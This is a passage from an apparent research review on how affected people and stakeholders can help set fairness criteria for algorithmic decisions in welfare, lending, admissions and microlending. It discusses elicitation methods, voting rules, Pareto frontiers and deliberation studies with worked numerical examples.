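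The issue of which facts a decision system should use is especially clear in public employment services. Schmude and colleagues describe a model that Austria's agency planned to use, which took account of gender, age and citizenship. It also counted caring responsibilities, but only for women, and compared everyone with a standard group of young men with secondary education. A rule against using such facts would have excluded the model without anyone needing to calculate an error rate.

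Results from Barcelona's employment agency show why people might want to compare smaller groups. The agency's staff search a commercial platform for candidates and draw up shortlists for employers. In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) analysed about 497,000 pairings of candidates with vacancies from 2017 to 2022. Overall results for women and men were statistically indistinguishable. But for jobs with mid-level salaries, the agency shortlisted women at 79% of the rate for men, just below the four-fifths threshold. It shortlisted non-binary candidates at less than a third of the rate for men, though the records included only 285 of them.

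The bias tests had no data on candidates' qualifications, which may explain part of the differences. Still, a guarantee that covered only the overall rates for women and men would have missed these differences. People aged 55 and over made up 15.6% of the city's workforce but none of the candidates, so no limit on shortlisting rates could have protected them.

### What a guarantee can promise

A guarantee can express some of these demands directly, some in part and others not at all:

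| Demand | Can a guarantee express it? |
|---|---|
| Keep the gap between named groups below a limit | Yes, as a formula |
| Leave out gender, telephone or zip code | Yes, as a condition on the model |
| Stop a person's group from counting indirectly | In part, by limiting gaps between groups |
| Decide each case correctly | In part, by limiting the share of mistakes in a group |
| Protect private data and prevent tampering | In part, through separate guarantees |
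| Keep checking for racial bias | In part, because someone has to repeat the test as the population changes |
| Listen to a person's circumstances | No |
| Let a human depart from the rule | No |
| Give families control, or money in place of a model | No |
| Have no automated system | No |

A promise to leave out a fact is the easiest to verify, but it may achieve less than people expect. Suppose a lender's model never sees whether an applicant belongs to group A or B, but does see whether they gave a telephone number. In group A, 80% gave one, compared with 40% in group B. If the model approves 60% of applicants who gave a number and 20% of the rest, it will approve 52% of A and 36% of B. Changing an applicant's group would not change any decision, yet the approval rates differ by 16 percentage points. Someone who wants to prevent this also needs a limit on the gap between approval rates.

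The lender has to know who belongs to each group to enforce that limit. It can still respect the wish to keep such facts out of the model by storing them separately and using them only for the test. One of the credit participants who objected to collecting data on gender made a similar exception for statistics compiled after the decisions. But people who distrust the institution may not want it to hold the data at all, and the parents in the workshops had reason to be cautious.

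A guarantee can address people's demand for correct decisions only in terms of error rates. Suppose a child welfare agency wrongly investigates 10% of the white families and 20% of the Black families reported to it, and a model would raise both figures to 22%. The model would satisfy a guarantee that covered only the gap between the groups, although both groups would be worse off. The agency could instead require proof that neither group's rate of wrongful investigation will rise. That would address the workshop participant's warning about hidden harm much better, provided that the agency can tell which investigations were wrong. It would still not assure a particular family that its own case will go well.

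A statistical guarantee about a lender's model cannot ensure that anyone listens to applicants. The lender can separately promise that a member of staff will hear every appeal, and a regulator can count the appeals and how many succeed. Applicants also need to know the reasons for a decision before they can respond to them. Sweden's public employment service has used an AI system since 2020 to help decide who may join a support programme, and *Too Far Away from the Job Market* examines how the service's letters explain those decisions to job seekers.

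A proof about a model's recommendations does not cover decisions in which caseworkers depart from them. But if caseworkers must follow the recommendations, nobody can allow for circumstances missing from a person's record. Workshop participants recognised this dilemma, as did many respondents to Bosri and colleagues' survey, who wanted human judgement but feared human prejudice.

Some affected people want no system at all. A parent who thinks the agency should spend the money on housing would object even to a model that passed every test. This objection differs from a Seldonian algorithm's "No Solution Found", which more data might reverse. The credit studies could not have measured this view, because they gave people a working model and asked them how to assess it. In St Paul, Minnesota, parents and teachers organised against an algorithm for identifying children at risk of entering the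 juvenile justice system, and blocked it. An agency can ask whether people want a model before it pays for one, or build and test the model first and then consult them, as Amsterdam did with its welfare recipients.

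## How can people's judgements be turned into a rule that an algorithm enforces?

Many people find it easier to judge a particular case than to state a general rule. Someone who can't define fairness may still be sure that two applicants with the same savings and credit history should have the same chance of a loan. Researchers have tried three ways of building people's judgements into a system. One is to ask people to compare cases and make the model's decisions consistent with their answers. Another is to model each person's choices and combine the results in a vote. The third is to show people which combinations of performance and fairness are possible and let them choose.

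### Turning comparisons into constraints

Jung, Kearns and colleagues (2020), in *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation*, show pairs of individuals to a panel. For each pair, a panel member can say that the system should treat the two alike, that it should treat one of them at least as well as the other, or that it may treat them differently. The algorithm then looks for the most accurate model that respects these comparisons, so the panel does not have to say who should get a loan, for example.

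Let Pᵢ be the chance that the system approves person i, and let wᵢⱼ be the share of the panel who think j should do at least as well as i. The algorithm minimises the error rate, subject to two conditions:

Pᵢ − Pⱼ ≤ γ + αᵢⱼ for every pair

(sum of wᵢⱼ × αᵢⱼ) / |A| ≤ η

Here γ is a gap the designers tolerate in any pair, and αᵢⱼ is the excess beyond it, which cannot be negative. |A| is the number of comparisons the panel considered, and η caps the average excess, weighted by how many people object to it.

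Suppose ten people compare two pairs of the lender's applicants. Six say that Dev should do at least as well as Carla, and nine say that Farid should do at least as well as Elif. The model gives Carla a 70% chance of approval, Dev 50%, and Elif and Farid 40% each. With γ = 0.05, the gap of 0.20 between Carla and Dev is 0.15 too large, so the average excess is (0.6 × 0.15 + 0.9 × 0) / 2 = 0.045. If η is 0.03, the model fails. Raising Dev's chance to 60% would lower the average excess to 0.015, and the model would pass.

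The algorithm repeatedly picks the model with the lowest loss under the current penalties, then raises the penalties on pairs whose gap is too large. The final system draws at random from the models picked along the way. Two applicants with the same 60% chance of approval can therefore get different decisions, which may not be what the panel meant by treating people alike.

The constraints also favour equal treatment because they all allow ties. A panel member who thinks Dev should do strictly better than Carla can't express that. A system that refused everyone would satisfy every constraint, and only the search for accuracy rules it out.

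Jung and colleagues prove a fairness guarantee for pairs the panel never saw. If the new pairs come from the same population, their average excess will probably be close to the average on the judged pairs. With n people and m judged pairs, the probability that the two averages differ by more than 2ε for any model the algorithm could return is at most:

8(2en/d)^(dk) × e^(−nε²/32) + (2en/d)^(dk′) × e^(−8mε²)

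where d measures how flexible the models are, k = ln(2n²)/(8ε²) + 1 and k′ = 2 ln(2m)/ε² + 1. For a linear model that uses ten facts about each person, d is 11. To keep the difference within 0.1, the formula then requires records on about seven billion people and judgements on about 190 million pairs. The proof shows that the method works in principle, but no lender could rely on this bound.

A safety test like the Seldonian one would need far less. The lender could form new pairs from people not used in training, ask the panel to judge them, and calculate the average excess for the finished model. By Hoeffding's inequality, 150 pairs give a margin of error of 0.1 with 95% confidence. A limit as strict as 0.03 needs a smaller margin, and a margin of 0.01 would take about 15,000 pairs. In either case, the guarantee covers the average over pairs, so the gap between two particular applicants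 could still be large.

The researchers tried the method with 43 undergraduates. Each student saw 50 random pairs of defendants from the COMPAS data and said only whether the system should treat the two equally. The students saw each defendant's record but not whether that person had reoffended. The algorithm then built a separate model from each student's answers.

Enforcing the students' judgements reduced accuracy, by a lot for some students and very little for others. The error rate was 32% without constraints and could reach 50% with them. Models tended to make more errors when students constrained more pairs (a correlation of 0.69), but even among students who constrained about 16 pairs, error rates varied by nearly eight percentage points. When the researchers pooled all 1,432 constraints, the algorithm could reach the lowest error rate with an average violation of about 25%. They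 infer that roughly a quarter of the constraints caused all the difficulty, though small violations of many constraints could produce the same average.

These results describe the data used to build the models, so they are not a test of the guarantee. The students were also not people affected by COMPAS.

### Judging child welfare cases

In *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems*, Cheng, Bullock and colleagues (2021) interviewed people closer to the decisions: eight social work students, five of whom had already worked as social workers, and four parents. The interviews concerned a model like the one Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses when someone reports suspected child abuse. The model rates each case as high or low risk, and staff then decide whether to investigate.

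In 90-minute video calls, participants thought aloud while using software that displayed invented cases based on the county's data. They compared pairs of cases, ranked facts by importance to find similar cases, and looked at the model's results for different groups. The researchers also asked whether a fair system should meet each of three criteria for each of five facts, such as the child's age and the family's race:

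| A fair system should | Child's age | Child's gender | Family's race | Share of answers in favour, all five facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the fact | 2 of 12 | 6 of 12 | 6 of 12 | 41.7% |
| Rate the same share of each group high risk (demographic parity) | 3 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 6 of 12 | 43.3% |
| Be equally accurate for each group (equalized odds) | 8 of 12 | 8 of 12 | 8 of 12 | 66.7% |

Support for equalized odds was weaker than the table suggests. Many participants wanted accuracy to be both high and equal, but some who endorsed the criterion would not accept lower accuracy for one group to achieve it. Participants also understood the questions differently, so a lender that simply counted the answers would be combining views on three separate issues: whether equal rates are enough to make a system fair, whether fairness requires them, and whether anyone should force the system to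 produce them.

Participants disagreed more about the pairs, and were unanimous on only one of the 14, in which one case involved a more serious allegation. When two cases differed only in the child's age, six people wanted to prioritise the younger child and five wanted to treat the cases equally. Given those answers, Jung and colleagues' formula would favour the smaller group because of how it records preferences. Equal treatment would violate nobody's constraint, while prioritising the younger child would violate the constraints of the five.

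Some participants found it hard to compare cases that differed in many ways, and the researchers left out most of the more than 100 facts used in real screening. Pairs that differ in only one or two facts are easier to judge. But Jung and colleagues' proof assumes random pairs, which usually differ in many ways, so an organiser who asks only about the easier pairs may not be able to rely on the proof.

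For ethical reasons, Cheng and colleagues did not interview parents who had dealt with the county's child welfare system. Twelve interviews are too few to show how common a view is. The families in Stapleton and colleagues' workshops objected to much more than the choice of metric.

### Combining models of people's choices

When people disagree this much, a system needs a way to decide. WeBuildAI, which Min Kyung Lee and colleagues published in 2019, uses a vote. They developed it with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh nonprofit whose volunteers take donated food to organisations such as food pantries. The system has to choose which of hundreds of organisations receives each donation.

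*A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) describes the participants as a few dozen representatives of donors and recipients, volunteers and employees of the nonprofit. Each person repeatedly chose between two possible recipients, and software learned a model that predicts that person's choices. When a donation arrives, every model ranks the recipients. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) explains that WeBuildAI then combines the rankings with the Borda rule, which gives a recipient more points the higher it comes in each ranking.

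With three pantries, first place might earn two points, second place one and last place none. Suppose the models of five volunteers favour the nearest pantry, those of four recipients favour the one in the poorest area, and those of two employees favour a third that is moderately near and moderately poor. The volunteers' and recipients' models all put that third pantry second:

| Pantry | Points from 5 volunteers | Points from 4 recipients | Points from 2 employees | Total |
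|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Moderately near and poor | 5 | 4 | 4 | 13 |
| Poorest area | 0 | 8 | 2 | 10 |

The compromise wins under the Borda rule although only two models rank it first. If only first choices counted, the nearest pantry would win with five votes. The choice of voting rule can therefore matter as much as what the participants say. So can the choice of participants, because adding ten volunteers with the same preferences would make the nearest pantry win under the Borda rule too.

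Many participants answered up to 100 comparisons, and the models then predicted people's choices between two recipients with about 90% accuracy. This accuracy measures how well the models imitate the participants, not whether food reached people who needed it more. The method also does not guarantee a limit on the gap between groups. The vote will partly cancel out random errors in the models, but it will not correct for a fact that all of them lack, such as whether a pantry has a refrigerator.

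People may also change their minds as they answer. In *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023), a practitioner who worked on a system for allocating resources recalls that many participants ended with different priorities than they started with. Someone might begin by wanting resources close to home, then start to consider poverty and income after realising that others might care about them. A model trained on all the answers would mix the earlier view with the later one. An organiser could treat the first comparisons as practice and ask people to repeat the exercise later, though this would take more of their time.

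Vineis, Perelli and Tolomei, in *A Participatory Learning Framework for Multi-Stakeholder Decision-Making*, compare several ways of reaching a compromise instead of committing to one voting rule. Their software learns how desirable each person or organisation would find every combination of decision and outcome, on a scale from 0 to 1. It then picks the compromise method that scores best on measures the user has chosen. This opens the choice of rule to discussion, but shifts much of the power to whoever picks the measures. The method also assumes that people state their preferences honestly, although a recipient organisation competing for food has an obvious reason to misstate them.

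### Seeing the options before choosing

People can also compare whole policies instead of individual cases. *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk* (2023) describes an online tool that asked members of the public to choose between policies for prioritising COVID-19 patients, based on data from the United Kingdom. Before asking people to choose, an organiser can remove policies that are worse than they need to be.

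One policy dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. The Pareto frontier consists of the policies that no other policy dominates. To see how it works, return to the lender's first table. Suppose a loan is worth +1 to an applicant who repays it and −1 to one who defaults, because of the debt and the damage to their credit record. A refusal counts as 0. The current system approves 48 repayers and 4 defaulters in A, a benefit of 44, and 24 repayers and 7 defaulters in B, a benefit of 17. The lender is considering two alternatives:

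| Policy | Lender's profit (current = 100) | Benefit to A | Benefit to B | Gap | Benefit to the worse-off group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current system | 100 | 44 | 17 | 27 | 17 |
| Pay for better records on B | 95 | 44 | 22 | 22 | 22 |
| Refuse more people in A | 70 | 17 | 17 | 0 | 17 |

If fairness means a small gap, all three policies are on the frontier, because each reduction in the gap costs some profit. If fairness means doing as much as possible for the worse-off group, refusing more people in A is not on the frontier, because the current system makes more profit and leaves the worse-off group with the same benefit.

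Gupta, Kalampalikis and colleagues (2026), in *First-See-Then-Design*, propose drawing the frontier before anyone chooses a criterion. They call the first idea of fairness egalitarian and the second Rawlsian, after the philosopher John Rawls. On a German credit dataset, a lender with a separate rule for each group could keep about 98% of its maximum profit under the Rawlsian measure, but less than 75% if it eliminated the gap. People who chose the egalitarian criterion without seeing these figures might agree to a loss of profit they didn't intend.

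The researchers also considered lotteries, in which an applicant's chance of approval rises gradually with their score instead of jumping at a cut-off. Lotteries can offer compromises between the cut-off policies. On the Home Credit dataset, with one rule for everyone and the egalitarian measure, they increased the frontier's share of the space between the worst and ideal results from 0.01 to 0.30 on new data. On the German data, this share rose from 0.18 to 0.35 in training, but only from 0.29 to 0.31 on new data. Some options on a frontier drawn from past applicants may therefore disappear when the lender tries to use them.

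Gupta and colleagues tested their method on datasets and chose their own values for the costs and benefits. Their experiments did not test whether applicants and lenders can use a frontier to reach a better decision, or whether people would accept a lottery for loans.

### What the frontier can hide

*Fairness vs Performance* (Wilms and Heitz, 2026) derives the frontier for a decision-maker who can use any rule, including a different one for each group. It proves that the best rule for each group is always a single cut-off on people's chance of success, such as their chance of repaying a loan. Under any other kind of rule, the decision-maker can raise profit by shifting approvals between people with different chances, while keeping the group's average benefit the same.

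Lotteries should therefore add nothing once each group can have its own rule, but Gupta and colleagues found that they still helped. This may be because their study compared lotteries only with rules that approve people above a cut-off. Wilms and Heitz prove that the best rule sometimes approves people below a cut-off.

Their example fits a treatment that saves sick patients but harms healthy ones. Treating a sick patient is worth 1 to both the patient and the decision-maker, while treating a healthy one loses the patient 1 and the decision-maker 0.5. When the gap in average benefit between two groups must be below 0.18, the most efficient policies treat patients in the better-off group only if their chance of being sick is below a cut-off. This narrows the gap by making that group worse off, since it leaves out the patients most likely to need the treatment. On a chart of performance against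 the gap, such a policy would look like a reasonable compromise. Anyone choosing from a frontier should therefore see how each policy treats different people, as well as its two scores.

The result is more useful as a benchmark, because it is a proved limit on what any rule can achieve with the same data. A regulator could use it to check whether a lender could have had a smaller gap at the same profit, a question that also arises in discrimination lawsuits. To locate the limit in practice, the regulator needs only an estimate of how repayment chances are distributed in each group, not a model that predicts them for each applicant.

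However, the theorem handles only one fairness score at a time, so it does not cover equalized odds, which requires each of two error rates to be equal across groups. Cheng and colleagues' participants supported equalized odds more than any other criterion.

Wilms and Heitz also examined a model that predicts income without seeing which group people belong to. As its designers pushed for a smaller gap between the two groups, the model used facts related to group membership and came close to applying a separate cut-off to each. Someone who asks a lender to leave out gender so that everyone faces the same standard may therefore not get that.

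### How large is the trade-off in practice?

Some organisations may have little to trade. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, studied four settings in which a programme can help only a limited number of people or places:

| Setting | What the model selects | Groups compared |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health outreach in Johnson County, Kansas | 500 people at risk of going to jail | Race and ethnicity |
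| Housing inspections in San Jose, California | Buildings likely to have serious violations | Richer and poorer neighbourhoods |
| Support for students in El Salvador | 10,000 students at risk of dropping out | Students much older than their classmates, and others |
| School crowdfunding in the United States | 1,000 projects at risk of missing their target | Richer and poorer schools |

The researchers compared recall, the share of those in need whom the programme reaches, so their criterion was a form of equal opportunity. In Kansas, the uncorrected models had 50% higher recall for white people than for others, and the disparity in El Salvador reached 250%. The researchers then gave each group its own cut-off, kept the total number of places the same, and tested the corrected models on later data. Fairness improved substantially in all four settings, and the share of selected cases that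 needed help changed by at most one percentage point.

A likely reason is that the correction mostly swaps cases near the cut-off. Suppose the Kansas programme replaces 40 people whose risk of going to jail is 40% with 40 people whose risk is 37%. On average, it would select 1.2 fewer people who need help, which is 0.24% of its 500 places.

Other studies suggest the size of the trade-off depends on the criterion. Hardt and colleagues calculated that equal opportunity would reduce a lender's profit much less than demographic parity would, and Gupta and colleagues later found a similar contrast between the Rawlsian and egalitarian measures. Rodolfa and colleagues studied a criterion with a relatively small trade-off, in programmes that hand out a fixed number of benefits, so a lender can't assume its own trade-off will be as small. But it can measure the trade-off before asking applicants'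 representatives to give anything up.

### Who writes the menu?

All three methods ask people to respond to something somebody else has prepared. Samantha Robertson and Niloufar Salehi object to this in *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?* (2020), which examines how San Francisco assigned children to public schools. Families could rank schools, but a ranking captures only roughly and in part what a family values and needs. It shows which schools a family prefers, but not whether any of them is good enough. Robertson and Salehi conclude that a process that appears democratic can still produce an autocratic system in which people struggle to intervene when something goes wrong.

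Cheng and colleagues describe a tool for setting school start times in Boston that was meant to cut the cost of buses, improve racial equity and suit the sleep patterns of children of different ages. It did not account for families with children at several schools, and the burden would have fallen hardest on poorer parents with inflexible working hours. The city never adopted the schedule. A frontier of cost against racial equity would have contained only schedules that also failed to account for these families.

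Adding an option can even change which of the existing options wins. Suppose the food donation example has a fourth pantry, slightly further away than the nearest one. The five volunteers' models rank it second and the other six rank it last. With three points for first place, the nearest pantry now wins with 21 points to the compromise's 19. Yet all 11 models prefer the nearest pantry to the new one, and none has changed its ranking of the original three.

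Jung and colleagues designed their method partly so that people could do more than vote on whether demographic parity or equalized odds is best. Their panel can express ideas of fairness that have no simple formula. *A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework* (Rahman, Pan and Foulds, 2025) uses the approach that Jung and colleagues rejected. People assign weights to eight ready-made metrics and to accuracy, and can negotiate over the weights. Some of the metrics compare only people who are alike on a few "fair" facts, such as assets and credit score, so whoever picks those facts makes much of the moral judgement before anyone assigns weights.

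However, pairwise comparisons also limit people's options. They cover only the facts on the screen, and the algorithm can respond only by changing people's chances. People have even more choice if they can write their own criteria, as participants in one credit study did, or give their reasons. One of Cheng and colleagues' participants pointed out that a family might use public assistance for many reasons, some of which could protect a child. Her point suggests collecting different data, but an algorithm that recorded only which case she prioritised would not have captured it.

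None of these replies helps someone who wants no algorithm, because a comparison between two families assumes that the agency will score both. An organiser can partly meet the objection by including current practice and a policy without a model among the options, and by recording how many people decline to choose, but the organiser still chooses the options. Robertson and Salehi still see a role for preferences, but want people to have a say over what they can express preferences about. For San Francisco, they suggest letting families help decide which children get priority, such as those with a sibling at the school or a home nearby. If families weighted features of schools instead of ranking schools, the community would first deliberate about which features to include.

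## How do groups agree on a criterion, and who sets the terms?

A vote can combine people's preferences even if they never hear one another's reasons. Deliberation lets people exchange reasons before they choose, and some may change their minds. With either method, somebody has to decide who takes part, which options they can choose from and what happens if they disagree. Three projects, none of which involved a proved guarantee, handled these decisions differently. They dealt with credit, university admissions and small loans to people whom banks underserve.

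### Private preferences, then negotiation

Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2025), in *EARN Fairness*, describe a procedure for people with no background in AI. EARN stands for its four steps:

1. **Explain.** Each person explores a model alone, using software that explains eight fairness metrics with text, charts and individual cases.
2. **Ask.** The person ranks three favourite metrics, says how far a model may depart from a perfect score, and gives reasons.
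3. **Review.** A team goes over the definitions together, so that everyone is discussing the same thing.
4. **Negotiate.** The team chooses or defines a metric that all its members can accept.

The researchers tried this with 18 people aged 18 to 47. Each person spent an hour alone with the software, and all but one then spent an hour with a team. They examined a credit model built on the same German data as the later credit studies. They saw fairness scores, which were bias-test results for age, gender and foreign worker status, or for combinations of these, such as young women.

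Seven people ranked conditional statistical parity first. It requires equal approval rates among people who are alike in some relevant way, such as their savings. Six chose counterfactual fairness and five chose consistency, and both counts include two people who ranked the two metrics joint first. Equal opportunity and equalized odds had one supporter each, and nobody put demographic parity first. Supporters of conditional statistical parity said that savings, jobs and credit history are proper grounds for a decision. One participant objected that a person's age affects their credit history, so comparing only people with similar histories could hide unfairness to the young.

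People also disagreed about how much unfairness to allow. On average they would accept a gap of 9.3 percentage points between groups, but individual answers ranged from 0 to 30.

The researchers put people with similar preferences in different teams, so that each team would have something to negotiate. They asked for a unanimous result and otherwise left the teams alone. All three teams reached agreement:

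| Team | How it decided | Main metric | Additional metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Majority votes, then discussion | Conditional statistical parity | Counterfactual fairness, if someone complains |
| 2 | Turns to speak, a failed vote, then a compromise | Conditional statistical parity | Counterfactual fairness and consistency |
| 3 | A debate led by two members | Counterfactual fairness | Conditional statistical parity |

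Team 1 narrowed its options to two metrics by voting, then split three against three. One member argued that under group metrics, a man could be refused and a woman with exactly the same income approved. Another thought it selfish to consider only individuals. In Team 2, everyone presented their favourite metrics, but nobody changed their mind. Voting didn't help because the team would accept only a unanimous result. Team 3 reached agreement, but some members said much less than others, so the agreement may be weaker evidence of what the whole team wanted.

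Hearing other people's reasons may have changed which criteria the teams chose. In the individual rankings, consistency scored 23 points and counterfactual fairness 21, counting three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third. Yet all three teams included counterfactual fairness, and only Team 2 kept consistency. In Team 1, one member had pointed out that using consistency would mean explaining to people who their "neighbours" were, which that member had not fully appreciated when working alone.

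### What the compromises leave open

Every team settled its differences by combining metrics. This avoids having to choose between them, but it can leave that choice to whoever builds the model. Suppose the lender considers only applicants with high savings, and its model approves those who also have a long credit history. In group A, 70% of these savers have one, compared with 50% in group B. The model ignores group membership, so changing an applicant's group would never change the decision, which satisfies Team 3's main metric. But the approval rates differ by 20 percentage points, so the model fails the main metric of Teams 1 and 2.

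The lender could close the gap by approving some savers in B who have short histories. A saver in A with an equally short history could then complain that a member of B would have had a better chance. Under Team 1's agreement, the lender would judge that complaint by counterfactual fairness and have to uphold it. Each complaint it upheld would reopen the gap between the groups.

Relying less on credit history for everyone might satisfy both metrics, but it would probably lead to more bad loans. The teams could not see that effect because the software tested one existing model and did not build new ones. They also had to agree only on metrics, not on a limit, so a lender would still have to pick a number between 0 and 30.

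Proving that a model meets such a combination would take a lot of data. Suppose the lender divides applicants by age and gender into four subgroups and compares them at each of three levels of savings, making 12 categories. The average participant would accept a gap of 13 points between subgroups. To guarantee this with 95% confidence, using the Hoeffding test described earlier, the lender would need about 730 held-out applicants in each category, or nearly 8,800 in all, even if it measured no gap. The researchers had 200 test cases. A team that knew this might prefer fewer subgroups or a looser limit, so organisers should raise it during the negotiation.

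### Building a model to examine past decisions

People can also use a model to discuss how an institution already makes decisions. In *Deliberating with AI*, Zhang, Walker and colleagues (2023) did this with admissions to a master's programme at a US public university. They recruited seven faculty members, most of whom had served on an admissions committee, and nine current students. They held separate sessions for the two groups because a student might be reluctant to disagree with a professor who could later grade them.

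The software used records of 2,207 applicants from 2013 to 2019. Participants first saw how much weight a model trained on all 18 available facts gave each one when predicting the committees' decisions. Each person then chose which facts a model should use, and the group discussed these choices on a shared whiteboard. The software trained one model for each person and one for the group. Participants compared the models' weights, errors and decisions about individual applicants, whose names the researchers had removed.

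In the discussions, participants disagreed in ways that a list of facts would not have shown. One student wanted to include scores from the GRE, a standardised test for graduate applicants. Her grades had suffered because she worked several jobs as an undergraduate, and the test let her show what she could do. A faculty member thought the test was unfair to people with little access to preparation, such as a Blackfeet applicant in rural Montana. When a colleague defended the test, the faculty member was so hurt that she had to look away from the screen.

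She told the researchers about this afterwards and also mentioned differences in seniority and admissions experience within the faculty group, which they had not anticipated. Separating faculty from students had addressed only one imbalance of power. Asking participants privately after each discussion what they had not felt able to say would help uncover others.

The two groups also differed over which mistakes were worse. Nearly all the students preferred a model that admitted more applicants whom past committees had rejected, because it gave people a chance. Faculty members preferred fewer such admissions, and one worried about bringing in students who could not succeed.

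With a fixed number of places, neither group can get what it wants. Suppose a committee admitted 40 of 100 applicants, and a model also admits 40 but agrees with the committee on only 30 of them. The model has then admitted 10 people the committee rejected and rejected 10 people the committee admitted. These two numbers are equal whenever the model and the committee admit the same number of people. The choice is therefore how many places to offer and who should get them.

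Calling these disagreements errors also assumes that the committee was right. One student thought admitting more of the people it had rejected might correct for past bias. Equal opportunity, one of the two metrics the software displayed, relies on the same assumption. Here it would compare admission rates only among people past committees had admitted, leaving out anyone they had wrongly turned away.

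Participants found the fairness metrics hard to follow, so the researchers let them discuss which facts a fair decision should consider. The participants wanted the university to take account of disability and military service, record more than two genders, and find a better measure of social class than whether an applicant's parents had been to university.

All of them opposed full automation. Students suggested using a model to alert reviewers to their own biases, while faculty members wanted help with summarising applications. Many proposals, such as mentoring potential applicants and offering more funding to those admitted, didn't involve software. The researchers could not test whether any of these proposals would improve admissions, because the university had no complete record of how its students fared and none for the people it rejected. All the students in the study had been admitted,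 so it didn't include the views of rejected applicants.

### Employees speaking for borrowers

Kiva, a US nonprofit, runs a website where people choose borrowers around the world and lend them money, usually $25 at a time. By early 2026 it had lent $2.4 billion to 6 million borrowers. The site's recommendations affect which borrowers lenders notice, so Kiva has to consider what fairness means for borrowers, lenders and the local organisations that help people apply.

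Robledo Yamamoto, Mattei and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems*, held three online workshops with nine Kiva employees from five departments. Each workshop had two one-hour sessions. In one session, participants designed fair search results for a new lender, about whom Kiva knew nothing. In the other, they designed personalised emails for an existing lender whose past choices Kiva knew. In each case, they picked the three most important factors, weighed them against one another and considered who would gain or lose.

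Much of the discussion concerned matters that approval rates would not capture. Employees noted that a clear photo of a smiling face attracts lenders, which is unfair to a borrower without one. Some suggested rotating loans through the best positions on the page, as a farmers' market might rotate its stalls. Others were uneasy about "playing God" and wanted lenders to choose for themselves. The researchers grouped these concerns into three kinds and proposed indicators for each:

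| Concern | Difficult choice | Examples of indicators |
|---|---|---|
| How Kiva presents and informs people | Emotional appeal or less bias; more context or less clutter | Emotion in photos, borrowers' age and gender, depth of information |
| How Kiva selects loans to show | Steering lenders or leaving them to choose; a broad or narrow selection | Time left to raise the money, share of lenders who search for themselves |
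| Who benefits | Measured results or people's own views | Risk to the lender against benefit to the borrower, feedback on fairness |

Watching these things could help staff notice a problem and decide whether it needs a rule. They are not fairness criteria. Most have no formula and none has a limit, so nobody could prove that Kiva's system satisfies them.

When asked for a few key indicators, workshop participants most often chose the funding rate of loans close to their deadline or target, and conversion, which measures how many people become regular lenders. Employees argued that more lenders would mean more money for borrowers, but conversion can improve while some borrowers do worse. For example, if a page shows appealing photos first, 90 of 1,000 visitors might lend to borrowers with good photos and 10 to other borrowers. If Kiva rotated the order instead, 40 might lend to each group.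 Conversion would fall from 100 lenders to 80, but borrowers without good photos would receive four times as many loans.

A borrower might have raised this objection, but the workshops included no borrowers, lenders or local partners. The researchers say they had no access to lenders' details for privacy reasons, and that including borrowers from many countries posed practical, linguistic and ethical difficulties. They relied on employees to speak for the people they worked with. Employees may know borrowers' problems well, but they also have an interest in the website's growth.

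The researchers shared their findings with Kiva and, as of their 2026 paper, planned to build a dashboard that shows the indicators to its staff. The paper therefore gives no evidence that the indicators have changed what lenders see.

### What people could change

The three projects opened different parts of a system to discussion:

| Could people change this? | EARN | *Deliberating with AI* | Kiva workshops |
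|---|---|---|---|
| Metric | Yes, by choosing or combining metrics | No, the software displayed two | Yes, by proposing indicators |
| Limit | Only in their private answers | No | They discussed levels of fairness but set no limit |
| Facts the system uses | No | Yes, from a list of 18 | They suggested facts for ordering loans |
| Purpose | No | They could suggest other uses | They debated how far to steer lenders |

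The participants who could choose from the most metrics had the least influence over a real decision. EARN's participants could choose almost any common fairness metric, but no bank had agreed to use the result. Kiva's employees and the university's faculty could take their ideas back to work, while the students were not on the admissions committee. An organiser should therefore ask who will act on the group's choice, as well as how many options the group has.

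Choosing which facts about applicants the system may use seems a good place to begin. Zhang and colleagues found that people without technical training discussed these facts more readily than error rates, often by drawing on their own lives. Leaving out a fact may not close the gap in approval rates between groups, so participants could then look at the resulting rates and decide whether they also want to limit the gap.

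### Should people who understand the metrics count for more?

Verheyden and colleagues, who designed the FairAware dashboard, propose giving more weight to people who understand the metrics when an organisation combines many people's preferences into one policy. Before a group discussion, they would test participants and correct any misunderstandings. They worry that systems such as WeBuildAI, which turns each person's choices into a vote, may treat strong opinions as carefully considered when those opinions rest on a mistake.

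Someone who thinks equal opportunity means equal approval rates could argue confidently for equal opportunity and persuade a team to adopt a rule that none of its members wants. This risk is plausible because two people led the debate in EARN's Team 3, and confidence was a poor indicator of understanding in FairAware's trial. A short test before the discussion could catch such a mistake.

Weighting votes by score is much harder to justify. Suppose ten people choose between equal opportunity and demographic parity. Four people who scored 90% on the test prefer equal opportunity, and six who scored 50% prefer demographic parity. With equal votes, demographic parity wins six to four. If each vote counts in proportion to the voter's score, equal opportunity wins 3.6 to 3.0.

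That might be the better result if the six had confused the two metrics. But they may support demographic parity because they know past lenders in their area treated people in B badly, which makes the repayment records misleading. They may have scored 50% because they found percentages difficult. The weighting would then overrule them for not understanding the formula, even though they understood the problem.

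The test would probably also give less say to less educated people, who scored lower in the surveys by Saha and colleagues and may have the most at stake. A group using the test could also overlook important facts. In the admissions study, people who struggled with the fairness metrics still identified missing information, such as disability, that could matter more than the choice between two formulas.

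Whoever writes the test also gains power over the result, and test writers make mistakes. Verheyden and colleagues got the impact ratio backwards in their example of a misunderstanding, and a test marked on that basis would count correct answers as wrong.

Nobody has tested the proposal on a group. Verheyden and colleagues studied individuals and call for research on how understanding affects group decisions. In the meantime, an organiser could use the test to improve explanations while keeping everyone's vote equal. People could first describe the harm they want to prevent, which requires no test. They could then answer a few questions about each metric, see their mistakes and try again. If many people still confused two metrics, the organiser should postpone the vote and rewrite the explanation.

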